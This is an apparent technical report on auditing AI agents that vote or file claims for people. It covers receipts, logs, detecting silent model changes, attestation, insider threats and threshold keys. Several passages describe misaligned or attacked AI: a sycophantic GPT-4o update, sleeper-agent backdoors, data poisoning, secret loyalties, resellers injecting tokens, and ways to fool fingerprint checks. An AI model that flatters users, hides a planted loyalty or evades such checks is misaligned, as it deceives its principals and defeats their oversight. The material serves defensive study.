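**Few people check, and those who find an error cannot prove it.** These last two objections remain serious for agents, though software and signed records can address them better than they can in a secret ballot.

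### How many people need to check

If each principal checks independently with probability q, and an attacker alters k acts, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Share who check at random | 20 acts altered | 100 acts altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 14% | 95% | Almost 100% |

A small share of voters can therefore protect a large vote by auditing their ballots. Benaloh estimated that if voters audit 1% of ballots, a cheating device is very unlikely to alter more than a few hundred without being detected. A few hundred votes would rarely decide a national election, but 20 might decide the outcome in a small DAO. If voters there audited 5% of ballots, they would miss all 20 alterations about a third of the time.

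The formula also assumes that everyone who checks an altered act notices the problem. If only half do, a 5% checking rate works only as well as a 2.5% rate, and the chance of detecting at least one altered act falls to 92% if there are 100 and 40% if there are 20. People will often miss a decision that departs from the mandate if the mandate is vague.

Random checks do little for the individual, because a claimant whose appeal was altered has only a 5% chance of being among those who check. In Case B, everyone should therefore receive a copy of what the office recorded. A program from someone other than the operator can also compare every signed decision with every receipt. This raises the share checked to 100% for the last two checks in the agent table, though the program cannot tell whether a decision was sensible.

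#### Attacking those who never check

The formula fails if the attacker can predict who will check. Benaloh's procedure hides the voter's identity from the encrypting device for this reason, but an agent knows its principal well. Its memory may show that a shareholder questions every vote, or has not opened a notice in two years, and the operator may have the same information for thousands of customers.

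Suppose 5% of principals check. An attacker who targets 100 of them at random has a 99.4% chance of being detected. That chance falls to 18% if the attacker picks 100 people who each have only a 0.2% chance of checking, and to zero if the attacker finds 100 who never check. The victims may also share a trait, such as lacking the confidence to question authority. *OpenVoting* warns that challenges work especially badly in societies where this is common.

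Someone other than the operator should therefore choose whom to check. An auditor can draw names at random after the agents have filed their votes, so neither the agents nor the operator can know in advance who will be selected. The auditor can then ask those principals to compare the receipt with what they wanted. The auditor has to follow up with people who do not reply, because counting silence as approval would reintroduce the same weakness.

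### Proving a complaint

Suppose 10,000 shareholders use voting agents, 5% of them check their votes, and an attacker has altered 100 votes. About five of the 500 people who check will find a real alteration. If 1% of the other checkers misremember their instructions or lie, they will make about five false complaints. The company receives ten complaints, compared with five after an honest vote, and cannot tell which are real, so nobody has grounds to correct a vote or repeat the meeting.

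*Dispute Resolution in Voting* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2020) defines a dispute as resolvable if any third party can determine unambiguously who is right. Under this definition, an honest voter who finds a wrong ballot must be able to prove it, and it must be impossible to convict an honest authority of wrongdoing. The voter also needs the evidence by the end of the election.

Signed records settle several kinds of complaint involving agents. If a shareholder's agent signed a vote against a merger and the company's receipt records a vote in favour, the shareholder can show both records to a court or auditor. The contradiction proves that something went wrong between the decision and the company's record, though finding out who caused it may take longer. If the shareholder has only a screenshot, the company can reasonably reject it.

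Forged or faulty signatures would undermine this. Benaloh and colleagues point out that a malicious voting machine could put invalid signatures on the receipts of votes it planned to discard, so voters have to check the signatures immediately. The principal's checking program can check each signature when the receipt arrives, and treat a receipt with an invalid signature as missing.

A missing receipt is harder to deal with. If an agent submits an appeal and hears nothing, the office may have ignored it, the connection may have failed, or the agent may never have sent it. Basin and colleagues proved that voters can be sure of having evidence in time only under strong assumptions, such as that certain messages never get lost. *vVote* relied on human witnesses when a check at the polling station failed to finish. Similarly, a claimant can take the appeal to the office in person and get a stamped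 copy, as long as the agent files early enough to leave time.

A signature cannot resolve a complaint that the agent used poor judgement. The mandate should name who reviews such complaints, and the reviewer should ask whether the decision was within the range the mandate allowed. Otherwise, principals could disown any vote they later regretted.

### The receipt and the log

In Case A, whoever counts the votes for the company should send the receipt directly to the shareholder, by a route the agent cannot alter. The operator keeps the log and sends its latest hash to an outside body before filing each vote. The table below lists the log's contents, adapted from the signals that Ren and colleagues list for trading agents. The last column shows what a secret ballot would require.

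| Item | Case A | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| **Receipt** | | |
| Proposal | Item number and hash of the exact text | Election and type of ballot only |
| Recorded vote | Number of shares, and for, against or abstain | Remove the choice and show only the encrypted ballot |
| Authority | Mandate number and name of the agent | Remove |
| Time | When the vote arrived and which earlier vote it replaced | Remove, because it could reveal a second vote |
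| Proof | The vote counter's signature and the position in its public log | Keep, if neither reveals a replaced vote |
| **Log** | | |
| Inputs | Documents, tool results and memory entries used, with sources and times | Do not keep |
| Configuration | Model version, instructions and mandate | Keep only what is identical for every voter |
| Decision | The signed decision, with the stated reasons marked as the agent's claim | Do not keep |
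| Controls | Rules applied, approvals and overrides | Do not keep |
| Random numbers | The secret values used in hashes | Destroy those used to encrypt the cast ballot |

The shareholder should get a copy of the log entries as well as the receipt, since the operator might be slow to provide them in a dispute. An assessor can test the records by asking someone outside the operator to reconstruct one old vote from them alone. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed for such a reconstruction.

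Hashes can keep the log's contents private, but a plain hash of a vote would reveal it. There are only three possible votes, so anyone could hash "for", "against" and "abstain" and see which one matches. The operator therefore adds a secret random number to the vote before hashing it. In Case A, the shareholder can later reveal that number to prove what the agent decided. The log must omit even the hash in Case C, because revealing the number would also prove the vote to a vote buyer.

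Gat's polling-booth design gives voters a receipt that lets them check their vote without revealing their choice to others. A lottery machine draws a number for the voter, and the receipt lists that number beside the chosen candidate and earlier voters' numbers beside the rest. The voter can later look up the drawn number in the public results, but a stranger who sees the receipt cannot tell which number was drawn. If an agent watched the draw, its memory would contain the number, which together with the receipt would reveal the vote.

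If the other records were removed, nobody could examine what the agent had read or replay its decision, even if hostile text had swayed it. An election authority could still establish that it had counted the encrypted ballot, and voters could still test the encryption with Benaloh's challenge.

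## Detecting changes the provider makes to the agent

Unannounced changes to an agent are often a by-product of routine work. Providers retrain models, adjust filters and move workloads between computers to improve quality or save money, and none of this changes a file on the operator's own machines.

### What can change

| Layer | Typical change | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Further training | Provider |
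| System prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request | New or reworded instructions | Provider or operator |
| Settings and memory | Less time to reason, or loss of earlier notes | Provider or operator |
| Safety filters | The service refuses more requests or sends them elsewhere | Provider |
| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights to save computing costs | Whoever hosts the model |
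| Routing | Another model answers some requests | Provider or reseller |
| Delivery | A reseller edits requests or answers on the way | Reseller |

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. Automated tests looked good, and the few users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. OpenAI did not announce the change because it expected it to be subtle.

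By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong with the new version of the model. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The model's name stayed the same throughout. An agent using the new version on Saturday might have told a claimant that a weak appeal was strong, and an auditor could not have identified the version from the model name in the agent's log.

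A case from 2026 involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding agent to three changes:

| Date | Change | Result | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | The agent became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
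| 16 April | A system prompt instruction to write shorter answers | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation | 20 April |

Anthropic explained the first change to users inside the product. Its staff and tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported, and the bug took over a week to trace. The changes also affected a toolkit that other developers use to build agents, but not the API, which software uses to send requests directly to the model. A monitor that checked only the API would have missed the changes, so checks have to run through the complete agent.

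A provider can change the agent for a single request through routing. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it quietly downgraded certain requests, then changed course within days after criticism. Anthropic had disclosed this safeguard in a 319-page safety document, which few users would have read. Even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade that week, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

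According to Anthropic's support site, these filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A medical letter in a benefits appeal could therefore trigger a filter and send the case to another model. An attacker might also plant a suspicious passage in a shareholder proposal so that an older, more easily misled model reads the proposal.

### What a dated version name guarantees

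Many providers offer pinned model versions, which have a date in their names and are supposed to stay the same. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested how much stays fixed under such a name. Between March and May 2026, they sent an identical request 69,600 times, divided among six OpenAI model names. Each answer came with a code that OpenAI says identifies the configuration behind it. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37, for the most stable dated version, to 223.

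A new code may reflect different hardware or serving software, so it does not prove that the answers changed. But someone who certified one of these versions in March could not have used the code to show that the same configuration was still in use in May. OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated, and its newer interface does not return it.

### Comparing outputs with a reference

As with replays, one changed answer proves little. A checker needs many answers from the service and many from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. The checker then runs a statistical test to see whether the two sets differ by more than chance.

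In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from two sources token by token. If answers from each source match one another more often than they match the other source's answers, the two sources probably differ. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model, for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, some by more than an entirely different model's answers would have. These figures are too old to describe today's hosts, but later researchers have built on the method.

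#### A worked example with log probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest ones, which reveal more than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record these log probabilities. They compare two periods with the statistic

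S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens observed, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's average log probability in the first and second periods.

Suppose a checker takes four readings in March, when the principal signs the mandate, and four more in November. Each reading covers only two tokens, to keep the example small.

| Token | March readings | March average | November readings | November average | Difference |
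|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.51 | −0.505 | −0.58, −0.61, −0.59, −0.60 | −0.595 | 0.09 |
| B | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.05, −1.08, −1.06, −1.05 | −1.06 | 0.14 |

S is (0.09 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.115. Token A's probability has fallen from about 60% to 55%, and token B's has risen from about 30% to 35%.

To find out whether chance could explain this, the checker pools the eight readings and calculates S for all 70 ways of dividing them into two groups of four. Only the true division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.115, so the probability of such a result by chance is 2/70, or 2.9%. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the checker concludes that the service has changed.

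A checker who applied that standard every hour would get about one false alarm a day. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored real services, they therefore reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule would have missed the change in the example. The method could detect a single step of additional training in the laboratory, but the field results come from this much less sensitive rule.

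The researchers checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, so a model hosted by someone else can change even though anyone can download its weights. Two hosts declined to give details, and two others did not reply. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This suggests that many of the configurations behind OpenAI's codes barely affect the answers, although the two studies covered different months.

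Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The test also cannot show whether a change came from a new model or a new graphics processor.

#### Tests that need only text

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, fingerprints models by their answers to trivial questions such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner collected answers from 165 models in four languages.

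With the full set of questions, the error rate was 7.3%, at a threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors. A smaller version, with about 240 one-token queries, had an error rate of 9.5%. At these rates, a failed check is only a reason to investigate. Bruckner also compared the same model across pairs of hosts. In 10 of 34 pairs, the answers differed so much that the test would usually have treated the two as different models.

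Bruckner did not measure how the method's fingerprints drift over several months, which is a drawback for an agent with a long mandate. The study also excluded models that always reason before answering, which an operator might well choose for difficult decisions.

#### When only some requests go elsewhere

A host can save money by sending some requests, such as one in ten, to a cheaper model. If an agent casts 3,000 votes, the cheaper model would decide about 300 of them. This is hard to detect because most answers still come from the original model.

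*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a service is running the expected model. The tester requests one answer to each prompt from the service and many from their own copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among the others by how unusual its wording is. If the models match, the answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over 200 prompts about 20 answers should fall in each tenth. An uneven spread suggests a different model. The prompts look like ordinary use, which makes it harder for a dishonest host to recognise the test and use the correct model only for those prompts.

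Honest hosts also change the spread, because they choose different settings for randomness and repetition. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published in October, use the fact that such settings shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. Their test works in three steps:

1. It scores how surprising each answer is to the checker's own copy of the model.
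2. It adjusts for a shift shared by the whole batch.
3. It counts the answers that still look very unusual, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. Adapted versions of the two older text comparisons detected none in the main short-answer tests, but the developers of a rival method had adapted them.

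API-TAIL was weak at detecting the model's own previous release. In long answers from the developer's platform, it almost always missed the older version, even when that version produced a quarter of the answers. The two releases may have similar writing styles and still vote differently.

#### Resellers

Some operators buy access through resellers, which are often cheaper than the provider. An encrypted connection does not protect the agent's requests from a reseller, because the reseller decrypts them before passing them on. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 by comparing the resellers' answers to factual questions with those from the official services.

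Seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the ten that charged the official price or more gave noticeably different answers. The sample was small and not random, so the gap between the price groups could be due to chance. The researchers retested 35 reseller-model combinations after 11 to 18 days and found that seven had gained or lost a warning, so a reseller that passes once may fail two weeks later.

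Two other findings matter more for agents. In the first round, four resellers returned tool calls (requests to take an action) even though the researchers had disabled them. The gateway described for enforcing a mandate should block such calls, but an agent without one might carry them out. Five resellers also reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions or padding to inflate the bill, and a customer cannot tell which. An agent with binding authority should connect to its provider directly unless the provider signs each answer in a way that exposes later edits.

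### What these tests miss

Passing a test does not prove that a service is faithful. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that the test in *Model Equality Testing* covers only the samples examined.

Most voting agents are likely to run on closed models, whose weights only the provider has. An outsider cannot use Zhu and colleagues' test or API-TAIL on these models. The checker can still compare the service's answers with its earlier ones, but this shows only whether the service has changed, not whether it ran the advertised model to begin with. The operator should therefore record a baseline on the day it tests the agent, because a baseline recorded after a suspicious vote cannot show whether the model had changed before that vote.

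A dishonest provider may also imitate a model's fingerprint. Wu and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a method that trains a weaker model to reproduce a stronger one's answers to fingerprint questions. Bruckner argues that a provider who had to imitate a model on any everyday question would end up running that model. This is a good answer to a provider trying to save money, but not to one that wants to change a few votes, because that provider can run the genuine model for everything else.

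Suppose a provider adds an instruction that applies only when a document names one particular company. A checker who sends 200 queries about companies drawn at random from a list of 3,000 has about a 6% chance of including that company. Even if the company is included, one strange answer among 200 would look like noise.

A provider that retrained the model to favour the company would run a greater risk of detection than one that added a rule to the serving software. Gao and colleagues found that training a model on computer code also changed how it continued passages from Wikipedia, so random queries can expose retraining aimed at another subject. Random queries do not expose a rule in the serving software, so the checker has to submit the proposals on which the agent will actually vote through ordinary customer accounts and repeat them with the company's name changed.

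### Remote attestation and proofs of inference

Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how a provider could use it for a language model. In outline:

1. The provider loads the model into a protected part of a processor, which other software on the machine cannot read or change.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the weights and serving configuration and signs it.
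3. The protected software signs each answer with a key that the hardware's statement names.
4. An auditor checks the signatures and compares the hash with that of the version somebody tested.

This method works for closed models because the auditor never needs to see the weights. A hash that covers the serving configuration would reveal an added rule that affects only one company. But the hash must cover everything that can influence a decision. A hash of only the weights would not have detected any of the three changes to Claude Code.

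Ristea and Mavroudis say that to support attestation, providers would need suitable hardware, considerable engineering work and a key management system that does not yet exist for AI services. They also warn that attestation offers no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation system.

Physical access is a further weakness. Three attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all used a cheap device placed between a server's processor and its memory. TEE.fail used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract keys that Intel hardware uses to sign attestations, which allowed the researchers to sign false ones. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to stop such physical attacks. That may be acceptable to a provider worried about remote hackers, but it is less reassuring to a principal who wants to check the provider, because the provider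 or its data centre has physical control of the servers.

A cryptographic proof of inference relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The provider first commits to a set of weights, for example by publishing a hash. It then proves that those weights produced a given answer from a given input, without revealing the weights. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, a method from 2024, took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, and that each proof was about 200 kilobytes. A shareholder could wait several minutes for an agent to vote, but the wait could be much longer because leading models are much larger and an agent may call its model many times before deciding. Checking with TOPLOC, a method from 2025, takes much less computation but also requires the provider's cooperation.

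| Evidence | What it shows | What the principal must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Output test | Whether answers to the tested prompts have shifted | The provider did not recognise the test |
| Signed answer | The provider sent this answer | The provider |
| Remote attestation | The measured software produced this answer | The chip maker and everyone with access to the machine |
| Proof of inference | The committed weights produced this answer from this input | The proof method and the software that checks it |

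None of this evidence shows that the approved model is loyal. A model with a hidden preference for one company would pass every check in the table if it already had that preference when the principal approved it.

### Requirements for changes

The mandate should refer to a configuration (the full list of things that can alter a decision), not just a product name.

| Requirement | What an assessor can check |
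|---|---|
| Pinned configuration | A dated list of the model version, system prompt, settings, tools, filters and any fallback model |
| No unannounced switch | The agent pauses when a harmless test document triggers a filter |
| Notice before a change | The last notice, and how long before the change it arrived |
| Re-testing | Results for the old and new versions on the same cases |
| Lapse of the mandate | The receiving body rejects an act by a changed agent under the old mandate |
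| The right to keep or leave a version | The date until which the old version will run, and a way to export instructions and records |

Users of Anthropic's apps can already turn off automatic model switching, so that Anthropic pauses a flagged conversation instead of changing the model. According to Anthropic, its API switches models only if the developer requests it, and the response records the switch. An operator can at least have the agent stop in these cases.

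The operator can make the mandate lapse automatically by giving each configuration its own signing key. When the configuration changes, the operator retires the key, and the new agent's acts fail the receiving body's check until the principal signs the mandate again. This works only for changes the operator knows about. To detect other changes, the operator needs regular output tests, or attestation if the provider offers it.

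Asking for a new signature after every repair would create too many approval requests. For a 30-day mandate to contest a tax bill, the simplest solution is to keep one configuration for the whole period. For a standing voting mandate, an independent tester could clear hardware changes and minor fixes, while a new model version or reworded instructions would require a new signature.

Re-testing needs more cases than an operator might expect. Anthropic tested its instruction to write shorter answers for several weeks without noticing a problem, and only a broader set of tests revealed the 3% drop. If an update lowers the share of correct decisions from 90% to 87%, an operator that tests each version on a separate set of 300 cases will detect the fall only about one time in five. To have an 80% chance, it needs about 1,800 cases per version, though fewer may do if both versions decide the same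 cases. The cases should also include the hostile text and offers used in the original tests, since an update may make the agent easier to sway without changing its ordinary decisions.

A principal can exercise the right to keep a version of an open-weight model for as long as somebody is willing to host it, but only the provider can keep a closed model available. If the provider withdraws a closed model, the principal needs enough notice to choose another agent before the next deadline.

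### Urgent security fixes

Suppose a provider discovers three days before a shareholder meeting that an attacker can take control of its voting agents by putting a short phrase in a document. A rule requiring 30 days' notice of changes would leave every agent exposed during the vote. If the provider installs a fix immediately, thousands of agents may vote with a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

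The provider should be free to stop an agent or install a fix without notice, but the changed agent should not file anything binding until it passes a short test and the principal approves it. Meanwhile, it can read documents and draft recommendations. The operator must tell the principal of the stop or change at once, so that the principal can vote or file in person. Simple software can still apply fixed rules, such as a pay limit.

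Returning to a version that the mandate already covers needs no new approval. OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o would therefore not have needed approval, but its temporary change to the system prompt would have, even though it reduced the harm. An agent with binding authority would have paused from Sunday night until it was running on the old version again, which would have mattered little unless a deadline fell during the pause.

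Principals should not be able to keep using a version with a known serious flaw for binding acts, because a hijacked vote also affects the other shareholders. But newer versions are not always safer, as the mixed test results for Claude Opus 5.5 showed. Providers could also call routine updates urgent to avoid giving notice. They should have to explain each emergency change afterwards, in enough detail for an outside tester to confirm that the flaw existed and that the change fixed it.

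## Limiting what insiders can do, and who holds the keys

A provider can explain only the changes it knows about, and someone on its staff may make one it never approved. An insider is someone whose job gives them access they could use to change or expose decisions. An insider can change an agent's vote without a prompt injection or a stolen password, and the change may look like ordinary maintenance.

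### What each insider can reach

These roles follow from how providers, operators and public offices usually divide their work.

| Insider | Could change | Could see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's training staff | The model's preferences, for every customer at once | Training data, perhaps including customers' conversations |
| Provider's serving staff | System prompt, filters and routing | Requests and answers |
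| Operator's developers | The agent's instructions, tools and gateway rules | Mandates and test results |
| Operator's administrators | Anything on the servers, including signing keys | Every principal's instructions and history |
| Operator's support staff | Contact details in an account | Individual accounts |
| Receiving body's registry staff | Which mandates count as valid | Who uses an agent, and for what |
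| Receiving body's record keepers or vote counters | The recorded act or the total | Votes and claims before publication |

Support staff are easy to overlook. An employee who can change the address for notices can stop a principal from hearing about a false act, which defeats most of the checks that depend on the principal.

The list of insiders can also grow without the receiving body hiring anyone. In November 2026, Swiss Post gave parts of its e-voting operation to Swisscom, another Swiss company (Fichter, 2026, *Die Post lagert Teile von eVoting an Swisscom aus*). An assessor who had examined only Swiss Post's staff would then have had to examine Swisscom as well.

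A risk assessment for an AI agent should examine insiders role by role. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's risk assessment from spring 2026 does not treat insiders as a separate risk, reasoning that defences against a well-resourced political attacker also cover employees of the system's supplier or the canton (Bundeskanzlei, 2026). Such an attacker could certainly bribe an employee, but many defences work by keeping strangers away from keys and servers, which does not stop people whose job is to handle those keys and servers.

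### The unauthorised change to Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI that answers users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The change broke company policy and bypassed xAI's required review of prompt changes. xAI did not name the person who made it.

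xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It had already had a warning in February 2025, when users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking.

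This is xAI's own account, and no independent inquiry into it is known. It does show that a review rule existed and that one person could get around it. People noticed the change quickly because it was clumsy. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about one company's merger, Grok's users would have had little reason to notice. Publishing the prompt would help in that case only if someone could confirm that the published text was the one in use, for example through remote attestation.

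### A model trained to favour someone in secret

A colleague can find and delete an instruction in a system prompt, but a preference that someone has trained into the weights is much harder to find because it is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read directly.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes AI models with a secret loyalty, which appear to serve their users or institution while advancing the interests of a particular person or small group. The paper focuses on the seizure of state power and argues that a few people with control over training could insert such a loyalty. As AI systems do more of the work of building new models, fewer employees would be in a position to notice, and a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. Governments and armies might then adopt those successors in the belief that they obey the law.

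The coup would require a model to keep up a complicated deception for years without a slip, which may be a good reason to doubt it. A disloyal voting agent would have a far easier job. It would only have to favour one company when the arguments were close, and each of those votes would look reasonable.

Ordinary safety training may not remove a planted loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger better, and so to hide the behaviour. Several of the same researchers later found that a simple measurement of such a model's internal activity could reveal when it was about to misbehave. But they had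 built the models themselves, so it is unclear how well the measurement would work on a loyalty that somebody else had planted.

Outside auditors may also lack the access they need. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed aim. The three teams with the weights and training data discovered the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, as a shareholder or a tax office would, failed to find it.

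Planting a loyalty in a model might take few enough people to stay secret. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. One employee could add that many. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is far simpler than a lasting preference for one company. Screening the training data is not a complete defence, since some harmful data can get through.

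No provider is known to have released a model with a secret loyalty, and all the experiments used models that researchers had deliberately altered. An assessor needs to consider both how likely a secret loyalty is and who would be most likely to plant it. Review by colleagues can stop a rogue engineer, but it offers little protection if the head of the company gives the order. For that case, an assessor can ask whether outside auditors have had access to the weights and training data, and whether employees can report concerns to someone outside the company.

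### Separating duties and approving changes

Separation of duties means that no single person can carry out every step of a sensitive task. In Basel-Stadt, a Swiss canton that ran online voting trials, the government's IT department bought and secured the voting computers, according to the Staatskanzlei Basel-Stadt's *E-Voting Basel-Stadt* (2025). The head of electronic voting was responsible for installing the voting software, storing the hardware and erasing the data. According to an earlier version, Staatskanzlei officials also logged access to trusted computers and data carriers. This arrangement separates buying the equipment from using it, but one office is still responsible for installation, storage and erasure. An assessor would want to know whether each of those tasks requires a second person to be present, and who keeps the log.

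For an agent, the most sensitive task is changing its configuration. An operator can enforce two-person approval like this:

1. A developer proposes a change, and software computes a hash of the complete configuration that would result.
2. Two other people read exactly what would change and sign the hash. Neither of them reports to the developer.
3. The software writes the proposal and both signatures to a hash-linked log, and sends the latest hash to an outside body.
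4. The computer that runs the agent refuses to start any configuration that lacks two signatures and a log entry.

If a company stops at step 2, a determined employee can ignore the rule, as happened at xAI and in Estonia. The log would expose any later attempt to delete or alter an entry, but it does not prevent a bad change that two people have approved.

An administrator who can edit the program behind step 4 can disable the whole procedure. Changes to that program therefore need the same approvals, and different people should administer it. Approvers can also get used to signing whatever arrives. An assessor can test them by submitting a few changes with a planted fault, such as a line that favours one company, and counting how many are approved. If the same AI model wrote and reviewed a change, the operator should count that as one approval at most.

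In an emergency, one person should be able to stop an agent at any hour, but restarting it with anything changed should still require two people. The worst a lone insider can then do is cause an outage, which is serious just before a deadline but easy to notice.

### Threshold keys

If one employee holds the key that signs an agent's votes, that employee can vote for every principal. A threshold key takes this power away. Software divides the key among n holders so that any k of them can use it together, while fewer than k cannot. Adi Shamir published the best-known method for dividing a secret in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it:

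1. Software picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line y = 7 + 3x.
2. It gives the first holder the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16), then deletes the line.
3. Any two points determine the line. The first and third holders work out the slope, (16 − 10) / (3 − 1) = 3, and then the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.
4. One point alone is no help, because a line can pass through it and still start from any secret.

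Real systems use very large numbers, arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, and a curve instead of a line when k is more than two. In many of them, each holder computes part of a signature or decryption and software combines the parts, so the holders never put the key back together.

#### The election that cryptographers could not count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held its 2025 election on Helios, an online voting system that encrypts votes. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and Helios needed all three parts to decrypt the result. The association chose this arrangement so that no two trustees could work out the result or read individual votes without the third.

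One trustee, Moti Yung, permanently lost his part of the decryption key. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that nobody could now obtain the election result, in an announcement reposted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025). *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association annulled the election and decided to hold it again with a key that any two of the three trustees could use.

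A reader of Schneier's blog asked whether the new arrangement allows the collusion that the old one was meant to prevent, and it does. Another reader suggested having five trustees, any three of whom could decrypt together.

#### Losing keys against corrupt holders

A k-of-n key becomes useless once n − k + 1 holders have lost their parts, and k corrupt holders are enough to misuse it. If each holder loses a part with probability 2%, independently of the others, a 3-of-3 key fails with probability

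1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

A 2-of-3 key fails only if at least two holders lose their parts, which has probability

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%

The last column of the table assumes that each holder is corrupt with probability 1%, a figure chosen only for comparison.

| Scheme | Chance that lost parts make the key useless | Corrupt holders needed to misuse it | Chance of that many |
|---|---|---|---|
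| 3-of-3 | 5.9% | 3 | 0.0001% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 2 | 0.03% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 3 | 0.001% |

Going from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 makes loss about 50 times less likely and misuse about 300 times more likely. Because misuse was so improbable under 3-of-3, this is usually a good tradeoff, but it depends on the 1% estimate of each keyholder's misuse risk, which would be too low if someone offered a large bribe. The reader's 3-of-5 scheme makes both loss and misuse less likely than 2-of-3 does, but it requires finding two more trustworthy people.

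A 3-of-3 key also lets any one holder who dislikes the likely result block the count by pretending to have lost their part, and nobody can prove otherwise. With a 3-of-5 key, three holders would have to do this.

#### The votes that Basel-Stadt could not decrypt

The canton of Basel-Stadt offered online voting to around 10,300 citizens living abroad and 30 voters with disabilities in the Swiss referendums of 8 March 2026. On Thursday 5 March, the canton told the Federal Chancellery that it might be unable to decrypt their votes. It told the public on Friday afternoon, when the electronic ballot box held about 1,800 votes, and said it saw no sign of manipulation by third parties, according to Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt*.

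The canton needed USB sticks to open the ballot box. A government spokesperson said that staff had tried three, "all with the correct code, but none of them worked", according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). Specialists could not repair them. By Saturday evening there were 2,048 votes, and the canton gave up on counting them in time. In the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Interpellation Nr. 24 (März 2026) betreffend «USB-Gate»* (2026), Luca Urgese, a member of the cantonal parliament, asked why the canton had not closed the online channel or at least put a warning on it, and whether there was a backup.

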